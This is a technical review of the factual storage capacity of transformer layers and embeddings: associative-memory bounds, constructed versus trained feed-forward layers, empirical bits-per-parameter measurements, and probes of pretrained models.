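(√N/d) √(2 ln N) = 1, or d² = 2N ln N.

At d = 1,000 this gives N ln N = 500,000 and N ≈ 46,500. At that point the memory gets very roughly half of its facts wrong.

Getting every fact right is harder, because crosstalk also changes the correct scores. Among N facts, the unluckiest has a correct score of about 1 − (√N/d) √(2 ln N), while its strongest competitor still scores about (√N/d) √(2 ln N). The two meet at ½, which means

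d² = 8N ln N.

Now N ln N is 125,000 and N is about 13,200.

Keys at right angles to each other produce no crosstalk, but there can be only d of them, so the same million weights hold 1,000 facts. Accepting small errors on every fact increases that number about thirteenfold, because the correct object only has to rank first. Hopfield networks, a classic type of memory that must reproduce an entire stored pattern, hold about 0.14d patterns, or 140 at this size.

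The capacity of order d² also depends on every fact having its own object. Capacity falls to the order of d when many facts share few objects, which is the case that Cabannes and colleagues mainly studied. Suppose half the keys map to Paris and half to Tokyo. Paris scores higher than Tokyo for a key k if (v_Paris − v_Tokyo)ᵀ W k is positive. This is the dot product of k with a single vector of d numbers, however many weights W has. Such a vector can split random keys into two arbitrary groups only if the number of keys is at most proportional to d.

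### The best possible matrix

Adding up outer products is only one way to choose the weights. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that, for large d, some matrix almost certainly ranks every correct object first if d² is above 2N ln N by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly none does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. They also proved that d² above 8N ln N is enough for the outer-product memory to rank every correct object first, in line with the rough estimate. At d = 1,000, the best matrix can therefore get all the facts right up to a limit of about 46,500, the same number at which the outer-product memory gets about half right.

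*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reaches the same threshold with methods from statistical physics and explains where the improvement comes from. Outer products leave the correct scores scattered around 1, so some facts have more margin than they need while others fail. The best matrix raises every correct score just above the highest competing scores. It stores about 3.5 times as many facts at this size, but with very little margin.

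These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large d. In experiments by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices of moderate size stored more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that subtracts 3N ln ln N from the required d², which would raise the threshold at d = 1,000 from 46,500 to about 67,000.

If each fact counts as log₂ N bits, the best matrix holds about 0.72 bits per weight at the uncorrected threshold, and the outer-product memory holds 0.18 when it recalls every fact correctly. Both are far below the counting bound, which is 16 bits per weight because each weight is stored in 16 bits.

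These limits depend on requiring the correct object to rank first. If N grows in proportion to d², without the logarithm, no matrix can rank the correct object first for every fact. Barnfield and colleagues use a looser test, in which the correct object only has to rank within a chosen top fraction of the candidates. By their formula, a matrix with d = 1,000 could keep it in the top 1% for nearly all of about 123,000 facts. Each fact would still have more than 1,000 candidates, so this would help only if later layers narrowed them down.

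### Adding hidden neurons

Without an activation function, a feed-forward layer is equivalent to a single matrix, so it can never store more facts than the best single matrix, however large its hidden width m. A small m restricts the matrix but reduces capacity surprisingly little. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, N ln N, where N is the number of facts, can still reach about 0.31d² when m = d/4, compared with 0.5d² for an unrestricted matrix. At d = 1,000, such a layer has half a million weights and can hold about 30,000 facts.

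An activation function removes that ceiling. Nichani and colleagues proved that a layer with m hidden neurons can store on the order of md facts, up to logarithms. Their construction fills the first matrix with random numbers, so that different keys produce nearly unrelated lists of activations. These lists have m entries instead of d, and two of them overlap by about 1/√m. The values still overlap by about 1/√d, so the crosstalk from N facts is now

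√N × (1/√m) × (1/√d) = √(N/(md)).

Widening the hidden layer therefore makes room for more facts even if the model width stays the same. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, the earlier estimate for getting every fact right becomes 8N ln N = 4 million, so the number of facts N rises from 13,200 to about 46,500. For one layer of Muse Glimmer, the same estimate gives about 1.2 million facts, but it assumes random keys, and the keys in a real model are not random.

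The activation function also helps when facts share objects. When Nichani and colleagues trained layers to map keys to 32 objects, capacity grew in proportion to md, with no logarithmic factor. This agrees with the counting bound, because identifying one of 32 objects takes 5 bits per fact, however many facts there are.

Nichani and colleagues showed that attention in a one-layer transformer can store all the facts by itself if it has enough weights. They also showed that the model can trade attention weights for feed-forward weights, as long as it keeps enough attention to pick out the subject and the relation from the rest of the prompt.

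The logarithmic factors in the guarantee for the feed-forward layer are large. The proof requires on the order of N (log N)¹² weights, while the counting bound is only N log N. For 10,000 facts, the eleven extra factors of ln N multiply to about 40 billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a layer of realistic size. The layers that Nichani and colleagues trained did much better, with md growing roughly as N log N. A group at Stanford then tried to improve the theory with better constructions.

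### Two constructions from Stanford

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap by giving each object a short code. Random projections can shorten the value vectors to a length proportional to log V while keeping the objects distinguishable. The first part of the layer turns each key into its object's code, and a fixed random matrix expands the code into a vector of length d.

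The construction finds the weights for each entry of the code using a gated layer with randomly chosen gate weights. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on the remaining weights, so each key gives one linear equation. For almost any set of keys, these equations have a solution if there are at least N unknown weights. Including the gate weights, each entry needs about 2N weights. The code has on the order of log V entries, so the whole layer needs on the order of N log V weights, which matches the growth rate in the counting bound.

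The later construction by Garcia and colleagues is closer to an ordinary outer-product memory. It uses a gated layer without an activation function, B(Ax ⊙ Gx), where A and G hold random numbers and B is the sum of the outer products of the values and the activation lists. For random keys and values, they proved that with high probability the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(N ln N/(md)),

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the second term is the worst crosstalk over all facts and competitors. The margin is positive once md exceeds C²N ln N. The layer has 3md weights, so it can store on the order of W/log W facts. If every fact has its own object and each weight has a fixed number of bits, the counting bound gives the same growth rate. A better design can therefore improve only the constant factor. This agreement concerns the number of weights, though. With limited precision,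 the construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits.

### Crowded keys and noisy keys

Real keys and values cluster in some directions, since questions about capitals resemble one another, as do the names of cities. Garcia and colleagues extended the margin bound to arbitrary keys and values by multiplying the crosstalk term by three penalties. The penalty for crowded keys measures how strongly a query activates other stored facts, compared with random keys. The penalty for crowded values measures how much the other values raise a wrong object's score relative to the correct one's. The third penalty is large when the facts a query activates also have values that raise the same wrong object's score, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling.

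The number of weights needed grows with the square of the product of these penalties. If crowding doubles the crosstalk, the layer needs four times as many weights to store the same facts, and still more if crowding also weakens the signal.

Garcia and colleagues tested the bound on realistic vectors by recording the inputs and outputs of a middle feed-forward layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it processed Wikipedia text. Their construction still needed a number of weights proportional to N log N to store N of these pairs. The pairs came from ordinary tokens rather than from facts such as a country's capital, so the test covers the crowding of real vectors but not how a model arranges its facts.

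Dugan and colleagues measured how crowded the values are with one number, which they call decodability. For each object, they find the output direction that best separates it from all the others, and decodability is the smallest of these separations. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of weights their construction needs. Decodability also explained more than 97% of the variation in the size that trained layers needed. Whitening the values, which spreads them out more evenly, cut the number of weights in their construction by a factor of up to 32.

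However, whitening makes the layer's output more sensitive to small changes in its input, including errors in the keys that attention produces. Suppose the layer receives q instead of k, and its output can change by at most L times the change in its input. For random values of length 1, the gap between two scores can then shrink by up to about √2 L times the distance from q to k. The fact is safe only if its margin is larger than this. Dugan and colleagues found that whitened layers stored more facts but that transformers had more trouble using them.

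Garcia and colleagues saw the same problem in a later experiment on editing facts by replacing a whole layer. They trained a feed-forward layer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors with the usual prediction loss. The layer gave the right author every time by itself, but only about 90% of the time inside a one-layer transformer. When they instead trained the layer to reproduce the author vectors themselves, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99.8%. The distance from q to k also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt, so a margin large enough for a short prompt may be too small for a long one.

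If every margin must be at least c, the bound requires md to be at least C²N ln N/(1 − c)², so a margin of ½ takes four times as many weights as a margin just above zero. For the outer-product matrix with d = 1,000, requiring a margin of ½ reduces the number of facts from about 13,200 to about 3,800. A layer inside a transformer can therefore store fewer facts than it could if it received perfect keys.

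### Constructed layers and trained layers

A constructed layer can match the growth rate of trained layers and still need many more weights. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues report that the design by Nichani and colleagues needs more than 100 times as many weights as a trained layer, even for random keys and values. Their own construction needed about 20 times as many. When they kept its two-part structure but trained both parts by gradient descent, they needed only about 4 times as many. Most of the gap therefore came from how they chose the weights, but some of it seems to come from forcing every answer through a short code.

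The best closed-form version by Garcia and colleagues needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained layer. It fits A and G to the keys and values by least squares instead of leaving them random. This probably matters a great deal, because A and G make up two-thirds of the weights, and random weights carry no information about the facts. The ratio was 4 to 8 with crowded keys and values, and at most 3 inside a transformer. Trained layers may lose part of their advantage inside a transformer because they too need extra weights for a safe margin. All these tests used small layers, with model widths of 64 to 128 and at most 16,384 facts.

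A public challenge from 2026 uses the same gap to test understanding: if we understand how a feed-forward layer stores facts, we should be able to choose its weights ourselves. The model receives two tokens and must return a label, using one layer of ReLU neurons. Entrants must write down weights that store as many random facts as a trained model does, without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser.

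In their own attempt, the organisers assign each label a set of neurons, which may overlap with other labels' sets. They choose the input weights so that all of a label's neurons are inactive for every fact with that label. An active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero unless all its neurons are also inactive.

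At 90% accuracy, trained weights stored about 9.7 times as many facts as these hand-coded ones, though both numbers grew with model size at nearly the same rate. At 100% accuracy, the ratio reached about 27 and was still growing. The fully trained model stored about 3.5 times as many facts as a hybrid with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights, at either level of accuracy. At 90% accuracy, hand-coding the input weights therefore reduced the number of facts stored by a factor of about 3.5, and hand-coding the output weights as well reduced it by a further factor of about 2.8.

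Researchers can therefore explain why capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but not yet how training fits several times more facts into the same layer. They can infer little from the growth rate about how trained layers store facts, because short codes, outer products and sets of inactive neurons all come close to the same rate. The hand-coded weights mark a label by neurons that stay inactive, while the trained models seem to use patterns of active neurons.

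## How many facts trained models have been measured to hold

Researchers can measure how much a trained model has stored without knowing how it does so. They generate random facts with a known information content, train a model on them, and calculate from its predictions how many bits it has retained. Most results lie between about 1 and 4 bits per parameter, and they vary partly because studies differ in their data, training and scoring. These results are for whole models, including attention layers and embeddings, while most of the theory deals with a single feed-forward layer.

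### Counting stored bits

Real facts are a poor test, because a model can often guess them. It may place someone called Giuseppe Bianchi in Italy without having stored anything about that person. Suppose instead that we invent people and assign each of them one of 300 universities at random. A model that knows nothing can only give every university a probability of 1/300, and identifying the right one then takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. If training raises the probability of the right university to p, identifying it takes only log₂(1/p) further bits. The model has stored the difference:

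stored bits = log₂ 300 − log₂(1/p) = log₂(300p).

A model gets credit for 8.2 bits if it is certain of the right answer and zero if it is guessing. A model that gives 30% probability to the right university and 40% to a wrong one gets 6.5 bits, although by the ranking test it has not stored the fact. Near the limit of its capacity, a model may therefore answer fewer questions correctly than its bits suggest.

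Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city, and its pronouns indicate the person's gender. The employer's city adds no information because the employer determines it. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 genders, for a total of 47.6 bits per person.

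The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With ten million people, that adds log₂ 16, or 4 bits, per person. The whole set then contains about 516 million bits, and a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 258 million parameters to hold it.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The models used GPT-2's design with a newer way of encoding token positions. Each time a fact appeared in the training text, usually in new wording, they counted it as one exposure. After 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models at every size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models learned almost all the facts when storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The ratio of depth to width, the number of attributes and the number of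 possible answers made little difference.

After 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. The same limit should apply to rarer facts in a well-trained model, because they too appear only about 100 times in the training data.

The models could also use most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Only models at their capacity limit were noticeably less accurate on these questions than when recalling the facts in the original wording, and their accuracy was lower by a factor of about 1.2. When each biography had one fixed wording instead of varied wordings, capacity was only slightly lower, but in earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models trained on such text could answer almost no questions about it.

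### Precision, experts and missing feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits afterwards had almost no effect on capacity, even in models that held 2 bits per parameter. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so these models reached a quarter of the limit. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The counting bound doesn't require this loss, because a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits. The rounding errors were probably larger than the margins of many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to account for rounding during training.

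They also tested mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks and only a few of them process any given token. With 32 experts per layer, the models used about 8.8% of their weights for each token. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100, whereas it would have fallen about elevenfold if only the weights used for each token counted toward storage. Storage therefore depends much more on the total number of parameters than on the number active at once.

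Removing the feed-forward layers was the most direct test of whether models need them to store facts. After 1,000 exposures, models without these layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, consistent with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention alone can store facts. But these models have fewer parameters, so they store fewer facts in total. In a GPT-2 block, the attention layer has 4d² weights and the feed-forward layer has 8d². Removing the feed-forward layer leaves a third of the weights, so at the same rate the block holds about a third as many facts.

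Feed-forward layers also seem to make facts easier to learn. After 100 exposures to each fact, models with these layers stored at least 1.5 times as much per parameter as models without them, though cutting the layers to a quarter of their size had almost no effect. Gated layers did worse than standard ones at 100 exposures, and GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA models, which use gated layers. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this difference to less stable training. It disappeared after 1,000 exposures, except in very small models.

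These results don't show how a standard model divides its facts between attention and feed-forward layers. Training has to store facts in the attention layers when a model has no others, but it may store far fewer there when feed-forward layers are available. Removing layers from a trained model doesn't show the division either. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that in models near capacity, removing the last of L layers could destroy far more than 1/L of the knowledge, so the amount lost doesn't measure how much that layer held.

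### Random tokens

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no patterns that would help a model predict them, so any improvement over chance in predicting a sequence measures how much information the model has stored about it. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method to study adapters, small sets of weights trained on top of a frozen model. LoRA, the most common kind, changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 trains 32,000 weights instead of a million. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a set of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

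For comparison, they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues had found for models trained from scratch in 32-bit precision. Adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and the largest adapter had the highest figure.

These experiments also compare adapters of equal size on the feed-forward and attention layers. With about 37,000 parameters each, the feed-forward adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53 after shorter training. The data were pure noise, so the advantage of feed-forward layers doesn't depend on language or existing knowledge. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter changes the vector at the current position directly,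 while an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions. These results are for new information added to a frozen model, and may not reflect where a model put its facts during its original training.

### Random labels and random strings

Song and Ye (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained two-layer transformers to give a random label to each pair of numbers. For numbers below 113, with half of the pairs used for training, there are 6,328 labels of about 6.8 bits each, or 43,000 bits in all. Across model sizes, capacity grew by 0.785 bits per additional parameter.

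Song and Ye also measured how long the models took to get 99% of the labels right. If f is the share of the estimated capacity that the data take up, the number of passes over the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f).

The formula gives about 37 passes when the data take up a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they take up half. It was not tested much beyond half. If the trend continues, the last part of the capacity would take so long to fill that most training runs would end well before it was full.

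Recognising a fact is a different task from completing it. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained small transformers to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings of the same length. They estimated that the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
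| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Guo and Li | Which random strings were in the training set | about 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for pairs of numbers | 0.785 |

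Longer training clearly increases how much a model stores. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their small model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of the training added only a few per cent, but stopping at 16,000 steps would have given a figure almost a quarter lower.

Differences in the training data probably also explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. A model trained on biographies needs some of its weights to handle phrases such as "was born on", which carry no information about the person, and it has to find the same fact under many different wordings. With random sequences, every token counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue a text it has already seen. None of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of data, so we can't tell how much of the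 gap the data explain.

Small details of the set-up can change the measured capacity several times over. Tan and colleagues placed the same adapter on a frozen model with random weights, where it stored 0.71 bits per parameter. That model could not produce scores large enough to make any token likely. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the scores raised the capacity to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the adapter stored on the pretrained model.

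The studies also score their models differently. Tan and colleagues count zero bits for a sequence if the model gives it less probability than chance would. Song and Ye subtract the shortfall from the total, which lowers their result whenever a model is confidently wrong. Song and Ye also report the slope of a line fitted across model sizes, while Allen-Zhu and Li report the best ratio of bits to parameters. The results, which range from 0.8 to 4 bits per parameter, are therefore not estimates of a single natural constant. The best supported figure for facts that a model can use to answer questions is 2 bits per parameter, which assumes long training on clean data.

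### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per biography, that is enough for about 336 million biographies. Each contains six independent facts, counting gender, so the model holds about 2 billion facts averaging 8 bits each. To learn nearly all the facts it is trained on, the model should stay below 1.8 bits per parameter, which lowers the number to about 300 million biographies. Learning the names would lower it further.

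The same 16 billion bits would hold almost 4.5 billion birth months, or about 900 million arbitrary tokens from Muse Glimmer's vocabulary.

The amount of knowledge there is to store is harder to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They put these texts at 20.5 billion words and believe, but did not measure, that they contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model that size would store about 70 times as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for Wikipedia and textbooks. Wikidata covers many obscure things that no textbook mentions, which may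 explain some of the gap.

We also can't apply these rates to the feed-forward layers alone, because the measured rate is an average over all of a model's weights, including attention and embeddings. An October 2026 study of minimum model width suggests that embeddings can hold facts themselves. At 2 bits per parameter, the 20.7 billion feed-forward weights in Muse Glimmer would hold about 41 billion bits, but their actual capacity may be different.

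### The room left for facts in a real model

For a model trained on ordinary text, 2 bits per parameter is an upper limit, because the model also has to learn much besides facts, and many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in its training text.

Useless text in the training data lowers capacity further. In another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven-eighths of the training tokens described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model's capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the other text, or roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 8 million biographies. The useless text slowed the learning of the useful biographies rather than filling the model's memory, since the model learned almost nothing about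 the other people. After 1,000 exposures, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the useless text.

When the useless seven-eighths of the training text described the same 1,000 people over and over, capacity for the useful biographies did not fall. Where capacity did fall, putting a special token in front of each useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. Web addresses might serve the same purpose in real training data by letting a model learn which sites are worth remembering.

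Guo and Li make a more general argument about how a model divides its capacity. If random facts are independent of regular structure such as grammar and logic, then

bits for random facts ≤ total stored bits − bits for structure.

They argue that a model uses its capacity for structure before facts, because a rule of grammar improves predictions in nearly every sentence, while someone's birth date helps only in the few sentences that mention it. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters made up answers for almost all of them.

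Guo and Li also fine-tuned an existing model with 2 billion parameters to recognise 10,000 real book numbers or, in other runs, 10,000 invented ones. Their LoRA adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. Guo and Li attributed this to the limits of LoRA, but Tan and colleagues stored about ten times as much in such adapters by training them only on random sequences. Guo and Li's adapters may therefore have had room for more than this training stored.

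A model without enough capacity to store every fact may assign high confidence to falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty. Guo and Li analyze a model that must judge which claims are true when true claims are very rare among the plausible ones. They prove that, under the usual training loss, the most memory-efficient strategy is to give all true claims the same high confidence and to give some false claims that confidence too. With b bits per fact, the model gives a share of 2^(−b) of the false claims this high confidence. At 10 bits per fact, that is one in 1,024, or almost a million out of a billion plausible falsehoods. No confidence threshold can remove them without also rejecting the facts. The proof covers an ideal case, but small models trained on random strings behaved similarly.

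We still can't calculate from these results how full any real model is. We would need to know how many bits of factual information its training text contained and how many of those the model stored, and nobody can count the bits in ordinary text as they can in invented biographies.

### Estimating size from recall of rare facts

Several companies don't publish the sizes of their models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried to estimate those sizes by testing what the models know. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, many of them about the founding years of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. Li removed 89 questions because they were ambiguous or their recorded answers were wrong.

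Across 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and parameters active per token only 41%. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented facts.

The same line also gives a rough estimate of a model's size from its score. A difference of only 8 points in the score corresponds to a 3.2-fold difference in size, so the 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In a check on the open models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

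The error may be larger for closed models. The line was fitted using only two model sizes above 1 trillion parameters, so the highest estimates are extrapolations. Refusals also lower the scores, because a model that declines to answer gets zero, just like one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

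Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code in an earlier version of the work did not score answers as the text described, and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty and published intervals instead of single numbers. Different penalties barely change how well the line fits the open models, but they still shift estimates for individual companies' models by a factor of two or three. The test is also somewhat circular, because five of the six models Li used to sort the questions by difficulty are among the 93 that define the line.

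Li argues that recall sets a minimum size, because every stored fact takes up bits. But the estimates don't use a figure for bits per parameter. They are based on larger models answering more of these questions, which would also happen if every model used only half its capacity. Li found that newer open models answered hardly more of these questions than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, not clearly different from zero, although scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over the same period. We would expect this if models of a given size were close to a limit on rare facts, but also if successive models encountered the same rare facts about equally often in training. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

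## Facts held in embeddings, with the feed-forward layer as selector

Most theories of how many facts a layer's weights can hold take the layer's keys as given, often as random vectors. But training also adjusts the embeddings, so a model could store facts there instead. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives an account in which the embedding of "France" is a sum of vectors for Paris, French and the other objects associated with France. The feed-forward layer only selects the one that matches the relation.

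### One subject and two relations

A small version of their construction shows how this works. We give each object a code of two numbers, each 1 or −1, such as (1, −1) for Paris and (1, 1) for French. The embedding of France is the two codes side by side, followed by a zero:

France = (1, −1, 1, 1, 0).

The subject's embedding is (1, −1, 1, 1, 0), the sum of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which puts Paris in the block for capitals, and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), which puts French in the block for languages. The relation embeddings are zero except for the last number, which is 1 for "capital" and 2 for "language". Attention adds the subject and relation embeddings, so for a question about the capital, the feed-forward layer receives the input (1, −1, 1, 1, 1).

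For block number b, the layer computes a penalty p = 2|z − b|, where z is the last number of the input. It then replaces each number v in that block with

ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

and adds the two blocks together. When z is 1, the capital block has no penalty and its numbers stay the same. The language block has a penalty of 2, which makes both ReLU terms zero, because v is only 1 or −1. The output is (1, −1), the code for Paris. When z is 2, the penalties are the other way round and the output is the code for French.

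None of the layer's weights depend on France, Paris or French. To add Japan, we write the codes for Tokyo and Japanese into Japan's embedding and leave the layer unchanged. In an outer-product memory, we would have to change W_out.

### Where the information goes

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the construction works for N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different one of the same N objects. Each code needs 6 log₂ N numbers. At that length there are N codes of which no two have a dot product above three-quarters of a code's dot product with itself, so the correct object always ranks first. With one block per relation, the model width is

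d = 6R log₂ N + 1,

and the hidden width is also of order R log N. The feed-forward part in the proof has three layers of weights instead of the usual two. Another version has no feed-forward layer at all and uses one attention head per relation as the selector.

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives a width of 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. In the theorems for fixed random embeddings, the required number of attention or feed-forward weights is roughly proportional to the number of facts, NR. The new result is consistent with the counting bound because the facts are now in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject and so doubles in size when the number of subjects doubles.

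In this example the table has about 4.7 million numbers for 65,536 facts. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the total parameter count is similar to that of the earlier constructions. However, the model does less computation because it reads one row of the table per token, while an ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights for every token.

### What training finds

Training might not find such a solution even though it exists, but Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had already found signs that it does, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers on the individual links of a large network in which many separate paths lead out from one central point, along with some complete paths. The models could produce the path to an endpoint even when that full path was not in the training data. A model that only looked up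 links would have to trace them from the endpoint back to the centre before it could name the first step. The learned embeddings instead reflected how far apart points were in the network, including points that never appeared together in training. They could not fully explain why training produces this arrangement rather than a plain lookup.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their account on one-layer transformers with random facts about 4,096 subjects. For comparison, they trained models whose input embeddings stayed frozen at random values. A width of 128 was enough to learn every fact about 16 relations when the embeddings were learned, but models with frozen embeddings needed a width of 512.

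At width 128, the feed-forward layer has about 131,000 weights, while the facts contain about 690,000 bits. To store all of them by itself, the layer would have to hold more than 5 bits per weight, well above the rates other studies have measured for whole models.

They also measured how the required width grows with the number of subjects, using 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, the required width grew logarithmically. With frozen embeddings, it grew linearly when the hidden width was fixed, and roughly as the square root of the number of subjects when the hidden width was four times the model width. In both frozen cases, the number of feed-forward weights therefore grew in proportion to the number of facts.

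To test whether the embeddings contained the answers, they fitted a linear map for each relation from the subject's embedding to the object's vector, then tested the maps on other subjects. In wide enough models, the maps were almost always right. The facts were random, so this accuracy could not have come from guessing. With frozen embeddings, accuracy was at chance.

Next they used these maps to change which object a subject's vector encoded for one relation. The model's answer for that relation changed to match, and its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

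In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced every fact. They drew a new set of random facts, calculated subject embeddings that would encode them under the old maps, and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. With the same feed-forward layer and no further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy close to chance.

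This seems to contradict Garcia and colleagues, who found that when they swapped the feed-forward layer of a small transformer, its answers changed to match the new layer. But they had put the facts into that layer before training the rest of the transformer. Where a small transformer stores its facts seems to depend on which weights training can change.

### Errors when the model is too narrow

If the width is too small for separate blocks, the objects of one subject have to share dimensions, and the selector gets a mixture of them. We would then expect a model asked for the capital of France to answer "French" more often than "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on 16 relations by comparing models of similar accuracy.

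| Embeddings | Width | Accuracy | Errors that name another object of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

If wrong answers were random, only 0.37% of them would name another object of the same subject. On average, the learned model of width 48 gave 36% of its probability to the correct object and 34% to the subject's other objects. When it was wrong, the correct object typically ranked third.

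Even the models with frozen embeddings made this kind of error far more often than chance, probably because two questions about the same subject have overlapping keys, which causes crosstalk. The two kinds of memory therefore differ in how often the error occurs. Ravfogel and colleagues note that language models also confuse related facts, such as one capital with another, but they did not test whether the cause is the same.

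The account may also explain why chains of facts are difficult. France's embedding contains Paris, but the Seine is in Paris's embedding, which the model reads only when "Paris" is an input token. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model answering k-step questions directly needs either enough attention and feed-forward weights to store much of the network of facts, or embeddings whose size grows roughly as R^k. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, a width of order R log N + k is enough. In their experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on chains of up to four steps. Without the written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations increased. The large models in *ImplicitHop* failed in a similar way, although they have many more layers for a second lookup.

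### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same structure in five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters, using 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's vector into the output-matrix row for the first token of the answer. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 58 to 66% of the facts about people outside the training set, and for 33 to 46% of those about films. The signal was weaker in the embeddings than in later layers. On a separate dataset based on Wikipedia, probes on three of the models reached 53 to 55%, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

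These correlational results show that a probe can read the answer from the vector, but not that the model uses the vector in the same way. Real facts are partly predictable, so a probe may sometimes guess the answer from the subject's name. The facts in the small models were random, which ruled this out.

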